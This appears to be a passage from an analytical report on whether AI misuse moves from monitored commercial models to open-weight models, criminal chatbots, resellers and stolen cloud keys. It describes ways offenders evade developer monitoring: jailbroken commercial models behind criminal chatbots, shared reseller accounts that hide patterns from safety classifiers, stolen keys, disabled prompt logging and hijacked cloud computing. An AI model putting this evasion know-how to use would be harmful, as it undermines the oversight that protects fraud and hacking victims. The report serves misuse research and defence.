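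These delays may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and an offender's task resembles a private test more than a public one.

Even so, a delay of several months can make little difference to results. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. A model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the goals, against 81% for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers. In the harder scenario, where the intruder had to pass from one organisation into another, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's completed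 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an offender who can tolerate failed attempts may prefer to make several with the cheaper model rather than one with the better model.

### The best open-weight models do not fit on a private machine

All these comparisons use models at or near the top of the open-weight range, which few people can run at home. The files for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, lists a set-up of at least 64 specialised AI chips for running it. Mozilla's figures also show that quality falls quickly as models get smaller. On the index it used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23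 points below.

The difference looked even larger in November 2026, on a revised version of the index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for the best closed model, 47 for the best open-weight one and 20 for two smaller models that people can often run locally. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models on consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. The models with the three-month delay that Raschka measured are therefore not the ones that give offenders the privacy they want.

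Offenders can get round this by renting a powerful server, though the rental company can cut them off, or by paying someone else to run the model. In AISI's cost comparison, a long hacking exercise cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Those figures use the prices that each developer charges on its own service. Anyone who pays DeepSeek's price is therefore sending their requests to DeepSeek, which can see them even though OpenAI and Anthropic cannot.

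### When leaving becomes worthwhile

An offender gains by moving from a commercial model to an open-weight one when Q + S < R + pL. Q is the extra value he gets from the better commercial model, and S is the cost of setting up and running the open-weight one. R is the trouble that refusals cause him, p is the chance that the developer catches him, and L is what he would lose if caught. Suppose, with invented figures for one year, that Q is $3,000, S is $1,000, R is $500 and pL is $3,000. Moving would cost him $4,000 and save him $3,500, so he stays. If a new open-weight model then reduces Q to $2,000, moving costs $3,000 and he goes, even though the developer's monitoring has not changed.

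A developer could therefore lose sight of offenders without making any mistake. But open-weight models' lag has not shrunk steadily. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months because the United States has restricted Chinese developers' access to chips and American companies are making it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers.

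For some crimes, Q can fall even if the gap between open-weight and closed models stays constant. A phishing email needs to be convincing, and once open-weight models can write a convincing one, the fraudster loses little when closed models pull further ahead. If open-weight models stay six months behind while all models improve, they will become good enough for one such crime after another, and Q will fall to almost nothing for each new group of offenders.

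Other crimes depend on acting before defenders do. AISI describes the delay as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An attacker who searches for flaws with a model six months behind may find that someone has already fixed them. But the attack can still work if users receive the fix late. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes had become public but before users had received them.

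The evidence so far is open to dispute. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April for fear of misuse, yet that there was little public evidence of major change more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert also argues that an accidental release of Mythos would have increased security incidents, but that the world would have coped. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, Lambert largely kept to this view but admitted to being nervous about it. A working attack on Firefox is also only one step, since the attacker must still get people to visit a harmful website. Even a sharp rise in attacks would not show where skilled offenders work unless investigators could tell which models the attackers had used.

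The inequality also gives reason to doubt that skill by itself drives people away. Experts can set up their own model more easily (a low S) and may have more to lose (a high L). But they attempt harder work, for which the best model is worth more, and they may be good at disguising their requests, which lowers p. Some of the most ambitious hackers therefore have reason to stay, which would help explain why Anthropic has caught state-linked groups on Claude, although such groups can surely run their own model. The people most likely to leave are competent professionals whose work an older model already does well, such as a fraud gang with a programmer.

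## Criminal chatbots and resellers that run on commercial models

Some offenders who think they have left the monitored services are still using them. The operator of a criminal chatbot that promises privacy may be forwarding every customer's requests to OpenAI or Google. A reseller, an unauthorised intermediary that sells cheap access to other companies' models, may do the same. On the third view, much of the misuse that seems hidden takes one of these routes, so the developer has the text but connects it to the wrong person.

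How much hidden misuse criminal chatbots account for depends partly on which models they run on, and their sellers have reasons to lie about that.

### What ran behind the chatbots of 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to find out. Some of its researchers later counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 advertised a malicious service built on a language model, and these covered 14 services. The team obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid three other sellers, including WormGPT's, who never provided access.

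The researchers found the underlying model's name in the source code of two services. For others, they examined the traffic between the chatbot's website and their own computer, or the page of the platform that hosted the chatbot. The model behind three services was still uncertain. To identify it, the team repeatedly put 20 malicious coding requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each one. The classifier reached a precision and recall of 0.87 in tests. It could only choose among the six candidates, but its results for the three services matched what the services claimed or what their traffic suggested.

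Six of the seven services with an identified model ran on OpenAI's models, and the seventh used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. This is easy to miss in the study, which counts four of the seven as using uncensored models. Three of those four ran on two older OpenAI models, which the study labels "uncensored" because they answered harmful requests freely, even though customers could reach them only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI retired the two models in January 2024, and the three services stopped working.

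Lin and colleagues also found 198 free malicious chatbots on two public websites where anyone can build a chatbot, and 196 of them used models from OpenAI or Anthropic. That share partly reflects which models the sites offer, because builders choose from those.

WormGPT is missing from the seven because the researchers never received access. Its maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had used GPT-J, an open-weight model, since its launch. He also said that it differed from other uncensored AI or a jailbroken ChatGPT only in its large dataset.

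### Why recent accounts disagree

*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, written by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro, describes the market at the end of 2025. They found that most services sold jailbroken access to commercial models, and they saw no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Their main example is Xanthorox, a chatbot that cost $300 a month. According to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, its creator claimed to have built its models himself and to run them on his own servers, without relying on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Trend Micro's technical analysis suggested that Xanthorox instead ran on one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's.

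In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* confirmed that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service. Google benefits from showing that it catches offenders, but it has little reason to invent a criminal product built on its own model, and it could check its own servers. Anyone who had relied on Xanthorox's advertisement would have wrongly counted it as a self-hosted model.

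Two other security companies give open-weight models a larger role. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a mixture of jailbreaks, interfaces to commercial services and retrained open-weight models, but doesn't estimate the share of each. BI.ZONE reports that about 70% of the uncensored tools offered underground are open-source models retrained to produce malicious content, and the other 30% are public models with a jailbreak built in. All these companies sell security services, but they have no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the role of either commercial or open-weight models.

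Part of the disagreement is about "commercial", which can describe a model's licence or where the model runs. Rapid7 says that recent WormGPT copies are often interfaces to "commercial models like Grok or Mixtral", but Mistral's Mixtral is an open-weight model. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe DeepSeek and Kimi K2 as commercial models behind a free criminal chatbot, although both are open-weight. A count by model would classify such a chatbot as open-weight even if its operator pays DeepSeek for access, in which case DeepSeek receives every request.

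A developer can more easily stop a criminal chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports on two chatbots sold on the same forum. The security company Cato Networks had traced one to Grok and the other to Mixtral. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so xAI could look for the chatbot's built-in instructions and cancel the seller's keys. The seller of the Mixtral chatbot could host the model himself, and then Mistral, which developed it, would have no keys to cancel.

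The samples differ too. Ciancaglini and Sancho focus on branded, paid services. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on posts in forums and Telegram channels, and describes both free and subscription uncensored models. The free ones are likely to be open-weight, because uncensored versions of open-weight models are easy to make and copy, whereas someone who gives away access to a commercial model has to pay for every answer or steal the access. BI.ZONE's announcement of its findings does not say how many tools it counted or how it identified the models behind them. If it sometimes relied on sellers' descriptions, false claims like Xanthorox's would have inflated the open-source share.

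Even if the 70% figure is accurate, it is a share of tools rather than users, and most of the tools may have few users. Suppose seven tools run on open-weight models and have 50 users each, while three run on commercial models and have 1,000 users each. Open-weight models then account for 70% of the tools but only about 10% of the users. With different numbers, their share of users could instead be higher than 70%.

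The cases in which someone investigated the underlying model favour the third view, at least for chatbots sold under a brand. Lin's team identified the models behind seven services, Cato did so for two, and Google and Trend Micro examined Xanthorox. Eight of these ten services ran at least partly on closed commercial models. The sample is small and mostly dates from 2023, and the underlying model may be easier to identify when a chatbot calls an outside company's API. *WormGPT* (2026), by the security vendor SOCRadar, argues that the more significant shift is towards models that people run offline, but it gives no figures.

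### What the tools can do

BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a finished attack tool. The best scripts had a sound structure, but their critical parts were broken or worked only partly. The worst scripts did not run. BI.ZONE concludes that such models can save an experienced attacker time on routine programming but cannot make up for a beginner's lack of knowledge.

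Other tests had similar results. For the Malla study, Lin and colleagues asked nine services for programs to exploit two known software flaws. They tried the 22 programs that compiled, and none succeeded. They also showed phishing emails to 83 people recruited online, who recognised 78% of those written by the criminal services and 69% of those written without AI. SOCRadar bought access to a chatbot sold under the WormGPT name in 2026. The chatbot produced a functional imitation of a login page, but its ransomware hardly worked.

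These tests may underestimate what skilled customers could do, since they could fix a broken script or ask again. But skilled people have little need for a criminal chatbot, because they could jailbreak a mainstream model or run an uncensored one themselves. Most customers are therefore probably beginners, much like the people developers already catch on their own apps. If so, missing them makes developers undercount offenders but doesn't greatly distort their picture of the typical offender.

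### A leaked customer list

In February 2026 a forum user posted what he said was the full customer database of a public website that sold a chatbot under the name WormGPT. According to SOCRadar, the database covered more than 19,000 users and included email addresses, payment data and subscription records. The site's operators have not confirmed the leak. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the news site Cybernews found the data sample and the poster credible enough to make the claim hard to dismiss.

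Probably fewer than 19,000 criminals were using the chatbot, since some people are likely to have registered out of curiosity and others may have been journalists or security researchers, like the SOCRadar staff who bought access to a similar service. SOCRadar found no verifiable link between the website and the original WormGPT. It thinks such sites are either jailbroken interfaces to existing models or scams that offer no model at all. If this site was a scam, its customers would have sent no requests to any model.

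Even so, the list is surprisingly long for a product that the Cambridge researchers seldom saw mentioned on forums. When the original service was operating in 2023, Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to two of its cryptocurrency addresses over about eight weeks. The leaked site was on the open web, so a customer could find it without joining a criminal forum. Forum studies could therefore describe members' views correctly and still miss most of the people who try these products.

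### Resellers and their ordinary customers

Resellers offer the same models as the official companies, usually at a discount and without criminal branding. Some open accounts in bulk, and others use stolen keys. The best evidence on what they deliver comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* calls these services "shadow APIs", meaning intermediaries that sell access through their own credentials, get round official regional restrictions and do not disclose where they obtain the model.

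The researchers found the services through other academics' code. They began with the 2,113 papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024 that had published their code. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model over the internet, in 21 cases through a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same API addresses, added any new services that appeared in those projects, and repeated the search until there were no more. In total, they identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

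Zhang and colleagues tested whether buyers get the model they pay for. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, sent all 24 a set of questions designed to bring out differences between models, and compared the answers with those of known models. This method was right 96% of the time in a trial with models whose identity the researchers knew. Eleven of the 24 purchased models (46%) failed because their answers most resembled those of a different model. Another three matched the advertised model but differed from it by a suspicious margin.

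Despite these failures, 15 of the 18 products sold as OpenAI or Google models apparently did lead to the company named, as the third view predicts. The other six of the 24 were DeepSeek models, which anyone can host. Seven of the 18 failed the test, but four of those gave answers that matched a different model from the same company, such as a newer version of Gemini. The remaining three matched an open-weight model from another developer, including two sold as GPT-5 that resembled a small Chinese model. The test can't prove where any single product's answers came from, and the researchers warn against extending the results to the 14 services they did not test.

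Resellers can supply the right model and still give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a medical exam correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though it passed the identity test every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not predict better results. An offender who uses a reseller to get the best commercial model may therefore get answers no better than those of an open-weight model.

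Most of the buyers in this study were researchers, not offenders in any ordinary sense. Many worked at institutions in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access. Others may have wanted lower prices or lacked an accepted means of payment. Because the team searched academic papers, it was bound to find academics, and its results can't show what share of all resale customers are criminals. But they do show that many people buy resold access for lawful purposes, or at least for purposes that break only the developers' rules and local regulations, so the volume of resold access can't be used to measure crime.

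### One account with hundreds of users

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms. Some of their customers were Chinese AI laboratories that used Claude's answers to train rival models, a practice called distillation. SecurityBrief UK reports that one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to detect. Anthropic has both a commercial and a security interest in stopping distillation, but mixing requests this way would hide a fraudster's just as effectively.

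Suppose a reseller serves 500 customers through one account, and 20 of them are fraudsters (the figures here are invented). Each customer sends 40 requests a day, so the account sends 20,000, of which 800 come from fraudsters. Most of those 800 look innocent, and the developer's classifier flags one in twenty of them, or 40 requests. That is 0.2% of the account's traffic, whereas a fraudster with his own account would have 5% of his requests flagged. The shared account therefore looks much more like an ordinary business with a few badly behaved users.

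Account sharing undermines methods that look for a pattern across one person's requests, but it doesn't affect classifiers that judge each message separately. It can also create patterns that don't exist. If one customer asks for phishing emails in Polish and another for help with malware in Portuguese, an investigator may infer that a single multilingual gang does both. The developer would then overestimate how versatile offenders are, although each customer was doing something simple.

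The user's apparent location is also unreliable, because the developer sees the reseller's servers and payment details, not the user's. A user in a country where Claude is unavailable may appear to be in one where it is available. If investigators learn that the reseller is Chinese, they may wrongly attribute all its customers' activity to China.

If the developer bans the account, the 480 honest customers lose access along with the 20 fraudsters, though perhaps only briefly, until the reseller switches to another account. None of them has been displaced to another channel. But the developer's records show one account that stopped and perhaps a new one that started, and the history that might have exposed a particular fraudster is now split between the two.

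The developer can undercount or overcount offenders. Say it has also caught 100 fraudsters who each had their own account. If it counts the reseller as one more offender, it reports 101 when there are 120. If the reseller instead spreads its customers over 60 accounts and the developer fails to connect them, it reports 160. This second error could be very large at the scale Anthropic describes, since about 73 networks of 20,000 accounts would equal all 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those bans involved resellers.

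Skilled offenders also use shared accounts, so these may cause a more serious undercount than the probably harmless one caused by criminal chatbots. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia and used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google warns that such pooling can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring. Each company would also see only the requests that the software sent to it.

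Google suggests that developers can find these intermediaries by analysing data about the networks their traffic passes through. This would identify the shared account, but separating its users is harder. Differences in language, subject and time of day could help, although two fraudsters who write similar emails in the same language would still look like one person. Legitimate businesses can attach a scrambled identifier for each user to the requests they send, but a reseller has little reason to do this because the identifiers would reveal how many people share the account.

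## Stolen keys and hijacked cloud accounts

Resellers need cheap access to expensive models, and some steal it. LLMjacking means using or reselling model access obtained through stolen keys, hijacked cloud accounts or exposed servers. A thief might find an API key that a programmer published by accident, or take over a company's cloud account, and then send requests or sell the access. The provider treats the requests as ordinary use and bills the company, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, a Polish account of a Google briefing.

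These thefts matter here only if they change what developers know about misuse. That depends on why people want stolen access and how much of their activity developers can still see.

### From Sysdig's first report to an organised trade

Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. Its first report, which Malware News' *LLMjacking* reproduces, described intruders who tested stolen cloud accounts for access to language models. The intruders used software that can put many accounts behind one address, so Sysdig thought they probably meant to sell the access, but it had no proof.

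Sysdig first estimated that a thief using Claude 2 could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. By September, when Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) came out, the estimate was over $100,000 a day because Claude 3 Opus was more expensive. Both figures were calculations of what a thief could spend, not bills anyone had received. Sysdig had recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's Bedrock service, 61,000 of them within three hours on one day in July.

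Sysdig could read some of the prompts, and about 95% of the content was role-play, most of it sexual. One user appeared to be a student in Russia working on a university project about a chatbot. The security company Permiso got a similar result that summer after it deliberately leaked a key to its own cloud account. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that thieves tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with over 75,000 prompts in two days. The vast majority were sexual role-play, and a small percentage involved child sexual abuse. Permiso inferred that the thief was running a chatbot service on Permiso's account.

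Sysdig's suspicion about resale proved correct. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), a later Sysdig account, describes an operation called Bizarre Bazaar. Its members searched the internet for exposed AI services, checked what each one could do and sold access through a marketplace.

### The cases of 2026

By November 2026, actual bills had exceeded Sysdig's estimates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, covers several cases from that year. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) says the victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report as saying that charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000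 in a single day, and that some organisations' charges totalled $1 million before they cut off the thieves.

In one case, a thief who supplied stolen keys to a resale service made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. According to Help Net Security, these requests left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, gives the same figures but does not make clear whether the whole bill came from those eight hours. If it did, each request cost almost $2, which would mean very long inputs or answers, such as those of an AI agent working through a large program. If the charges built up over a longer period, the requests may have been much more ordinary.

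An investigation by the security company Wiz suggests a far lower cost per request. Wiz followed two stolen keys after a wave of break-ins at platforms that programmers use to build AI applications. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft and then waited. Bulk use of the first key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The second key turned up after a week in what looked like a resale operation and was used for about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Of these roughly 2.5 million requests, about 1.7 million succeeded, and Wiz put their combined cost at over $100,000, or about 6 cents each. Because the cost per request may differ by a factor of 30, neither the number of requests nor the size of a bill is a good measure of how many people used a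 stolen key.

The speed of the requests is more informative, because no individual could type them that fast. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports that CrowdStrike recorded nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes from a hijacked account in May 2026. Many of them appeared to come from customers whose traffic the thief was passing on. Other bursts could come from one person's software. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes another case, from Google, in which a network of infected computers used leaked credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours.

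Adding up the victims from different reports would risk counting the same one more than once. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in August that stolen credentials had cost a victim nearly $1 million before it contained the theft. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report from the login-security company Okta, mentions an organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million, and so does Google's November report. Nobody has named these victims, so there may be three of them or only one.

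Security companies also have an interest in publicising large bills. Unit 42's report ends with a long list of Palo Alto Networks products that could help. Mandiant learns of thefts from companies that hire it, and a company is more likely to hire investigators for a million-dollar loss than for a hundred-dollar one. Even so, according to Infor.pl, Google's Jamie Collier saw only a handful of incidents at the start of 2026 but "a real ecosystem" by the autumn, with some criminals specialising in break-ins and others in resale.

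Underground prices support Collier's description. Google found that the average price of an AI account on the forums it watches more than doubled in 2026, while the numbers of both buyers and sellers rose sharply, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. More sellers should have pushed prices down, so demand probably grew faster than supply. But the average would also rise if sellers switched from private accounts to company accounts, which Collier says are worth much more.

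### What honeypots can and cannot count

Researchers also study theft with honeypots, which are decoys left exposed to record who attacks them. Symantec set up one that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the senders were finding out what the service offered, trying stolen keys or looking for configuration files. Some revealed much more, including one group that sent the full instructions for an AI agent meant to break into other systems, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

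Red Sky Alliance, a security-intelligence group, cites more than 35,000 attack sessions for Bizarre Bazaar, along with a marketplace that resold access to over 30 model providers. Several groups ran the sessions, and at least one was exploring the business systems connected to AI models, with no sign that it was reselling anything.

A honeypot can show that thieves are looking for exposed models, how quickly they find one and what methods they use. It can't count thieves, because one scanning program that sends requests from a thousand addresses looks like a thousand visitors. Much of the traffic may also have nothing to do with AI. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher's honeypot that contained no model, only 500 stored answers. It received over 113,000 requests in a month, of which only 23% were attempts to find or exploit AI systems.

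A decoy without a model also reveals little about what thieves do with their access, because thieves leave when the answers make no sense. Permiso avoided this problem by leaking a key to real models and reading the conversations. But those conversations cost money, and the researchers may end up supplying a criminal service while the experiment runs.

Even a honeypot with a working model attracts a biased sample. Sysdig found that some thieves checked whether an account was recording prompts and avoided it if it was. The 95% share of role-play therefore comes from accounts whose thieves did not check or did not care. Hackers worried about secrecy had more reason to check than people who wanted free erotic fiction. Honeypots can miss careful offenders for the same reason that developers' own records do.

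### Saving money, getting round a block and hiding

The simplest motive is price. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google Threat Intelligence Group as calling the cost of premium models and computing power "one of the primary barriers" for offenders who want to use AI. The resale service in the million-dollar case charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google concluded from this gap that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove that, because resellers have other cheap sources. Kirk describes a reseller with nearly 900 active users that relied on the free credits Amazon gives to new customers.

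Unit 42 says that many users of resale services are software developers looking for a bargain. Some may not know that the access is stolen.

Other people can't buy official access at all. Russian users lost access to many Western services after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sysdig's student seems to have been one of them. Okta thinks it "highly probable" that people in China are getting around regional restrictions, although its main evidence concerns mass sign-ups for free trials rather than stolen keys. Sysdig says the customers for stolen access also include people banned by a provider, but doesn't say how many.

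A stolen key can also hide the user's identity. Symantec's researchers mention anonymity and avoiding bans as motives, alongside cost, and Kirk notes that an attack through a stolen account is harder to trace. According to *LLMjacking in the Wild*, by Entro, another security vendor, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole keys from Microsoft's customers to get past safeguards and produce illicit content.

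Some thieves may not want the model's answers. CrowdStrike has a separate category for attackers who send requests only to run up the victim's bill. A developer who scanned this traffic might find nothing harmful in it.

### Displacement or ordinary theft?

Not all use of stolen access is displacement. Restrictions pushed the Russian student towards a stolen account, but he used the model for coursework. A fraudster who picks a $60 plan because the official one costs $200 doesn't count either, since he would return to the official plan if its price fell but not if its monitoring were laxer.

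Sellers' guarantees are weak evidence of displacement. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which reports discounts of up to 97%, says that some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the first account. Buyers evidently expect bans, but a provider may block a stolen account simply because its owner reports the theft, so a buyer who only wants the discount would want the same guarantee. Underground storefronts also sell jailbroken models alongside ordinary ones, which is stronger evidence because a customer who asks for a jailbroken model is trying to avoid refusals.

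Money probably explains most of the requests. Someone who wanted to escape notice would send few, whereas the thieves in the known cases sent hundreds of thousands within hours. But companies often discover a theft from the bill, so the known cases would involve heavy use even if many other thieves were discreet. At 6 cents a request, an offender who sent 50 a day would add $3 to a company's daily costs. A thousand such offenders would need 20 days to send a million requests, while the reseller in Wiz's second case sent more than that in 13 hours. Resale could therefore account for nearly all stolen requests while a small number of quiet users did most of the serious harm.

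The companies that serve the models could investigate this, because they know which requests came from the thief once a victim reports a theft. If they have kept the text of those requests, they could compare it with ordinary business traffic. A much higher share of harmful requests would suggest that stolen keys attract people who can't do the same things openly, while a similar share would point to ordinary theft. For the 2026 cases, Google, Unit 42 and Wiz have mostly reported numbers of requests and sums of money, so the best evidence on the content of requests is still the role-play of 2024.

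### What a developer can see when a key is stolen

When a thief uses a stolen key on a developer's own API, the developer can still scan the requests if the victim's contract allows it. Such scanning let Anthropic describe, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suspected extortionists who used one victim's key for roughly three weeks in attacks on others. But the requests arrive under the victim's name, and a reviewer deciding whether they are suspicious will naturally consider the victim's line of work.

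Misuse of a stolen key can be hard to notice when the victim's own use is heavy or unusual. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lost an API key to a thief who used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no large bill to notice. METR also runs such large experiments that heavy use and strange errors seemed normal, as ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports. Because METR has good reasons to ask models for dangerous things when testing them, a reviewer might also have excused requests that would have looked alarming from a retailer.

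Other victims have almost no AI traffic for an intruder to hide in. In several of Mandiant's cases, the company had not been using the cloud platform's AI services at all, and the intruders switched them on. A first request followed within hours by many more should be easy to spot. Wiz could recognise the traffic on its two keys by its volume, its origin and the software that had tested the keys. Red Sky Alliance says that a Bedrock request made with a stolen identity is indistinguishable from legitimate use, which may be true of a single request. A thief who sends a few requests a day from a plausible address would be much harder to find.

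When someone misuses a model through a cloud platform, the company that developed it may see nothing. Sysdig and Permiso both recorded thefts on Bedrock, and the 800,000 requests made with Wiz's first key also went to Bedrock. If someone used Claude through one of these accounts, AWS's automated checks could have flagged them, but Anthropic would not normally have seen the prompts. The victim may have no record of the text either, because Bedrock's basic activity log records which model was used, but not the prompt or answer. Customers can keep a fuller log, but Sysdig saw intruders turn it off.

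A thief who wants privacy would do even better to steal access from a bank or hospital whose enterprise contract excludes data retention. When the victim discovered the theft, investigators would have no stored text to show what the thief was doing.

As with a reseller's accounts, a developer that notices the misuse may still blame the wrong person. If it doesn't learn of the theft, it may record a transport company in Brazil as the source of phishing emails that a Romanian fraudster wrote for victims in Germany. It would then know what its model was used for but be mistaken about who used it and where they work.

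### When thieves take the computers instead

Some intruders use a victim's cloud account to run their own model. Google suspects a China-linked espionage group, which it calls UNC6508, of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that running the model there gave the attackers free computing power and let them avoid some of the monitoring on commercial services.

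No developer sees these requests. The cloud company can see that a customer has started powerful machines, and the customer can see the cost, but neither will normally know what the intruder is asking the model. Detection depends mostly on the victim's security staff, who may not notice an extra job if the victim is a research institute that already runs large computing jobs.

Stolen computing power also removes an obstacle to leaving commercial models, because an offender no longer has to rent a server to run the largest open-weight ones. When an offender hijacks a cloud account, the victim gets the bill and the account stays in the victim's name. ITmedia describes a Mandiant case in which an intruder asked the cloud platform to raise the victim's limit on graphics processors and then started several large machines. According to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*, other intruders look for company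 servers that run open-weight models, then install their own models on them.

It is hard to say whether UNC6508 chose this method to escape monitoring. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the method kept the group's prompts away from commercial APIs, but that may not have been its purpose. A state-backed group presumably has less need to save money than a fraudster does, so secrecy is the likelier reason. The group might also have wanted to process stolen documents inside the network because someone could notice them being sent out.

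An intruder can use both methods. The intruder who ordered the extra processors also turned on Gemini Enterprise, a commercial Google product, in the victim's account. Google could in principle have detected the requests to Gemini, but not those to any model the intruder ran on the machines.

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told reporters that "LLM-jacking" had grown significantly in 2026. He uses the term for both the sale of stolen accounts and the theft of computing power. If most of the growth was in stolen accounts, cloud companies and developers are receiving more misuse under other people's names, and could find some of it by detecting the thefts. If most of it was in stolen computing power, more of the misuse has moved to machines where they can't read it.

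## Whether bans and refusals make offenders leave, return or stop

A hacker banned by one company can continue if he is able to rent, steal or download another model. But many offenders are less determined, and a ban or a few refusals may be enough to make them stop. If restrictions mostly make people stop, developers can tighten them without losing sight of much misuse, but if people mostly move elsewhere, each new safeguard hides some more of it.

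### A model of channel choice

The inequality for moving to an open-weight model leaves out the choice to stop. To include it, give each channel a value to the offender over a year:

V = G − C − pL

G is what the model's answers are worth to the offender, and C is the money and effort he spends, including on getting around refusals. As before, p is his chance of being caught and L is his loss if he is. He picks the channel with the highest V. If V is negative for every channel, he doesn't use AI, though he may still commit the crime by older means.

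In a hypothetical example, a casual fraudster uses AI to write scam messages and would lose only some accounts and a few days' work if caught, while a well-funded intruder breaks into company networks and would lose tools and months of preparation. The developer then improves its monitoring, which raises p, the chance of being caught, from 10% to 50% for both. The example assumes that p is zero on a private open-weight model.

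| Offender and channel | G | C | L | V at 10% | V at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster, monitored service | $1,000 | $200 | $400 | $760 | $600 |
| Fraudster, private model | $700 | $600 | none | $100 | $100 |
| Intruder, monitored service | $100,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 | $75,000 | −$5,000 |
| Intruder, private model | $70,000 | $20,000 | none | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The fraudster stays and the intruder leaves, but two plausible changes would reverse these outcomes. If a free program makes private models easy to install, the fraudster's C falls from $600 to $50 and his private model is worth $650. He would still have stayed under the old monitoring, but under the new monitoring he leaves. If the intruder uses a stolen key, detection leads investigators to the key's owner and costs the intruder only $50,000. The monitored service is then worth $70,000 to him even at the higher p, so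 he stays.

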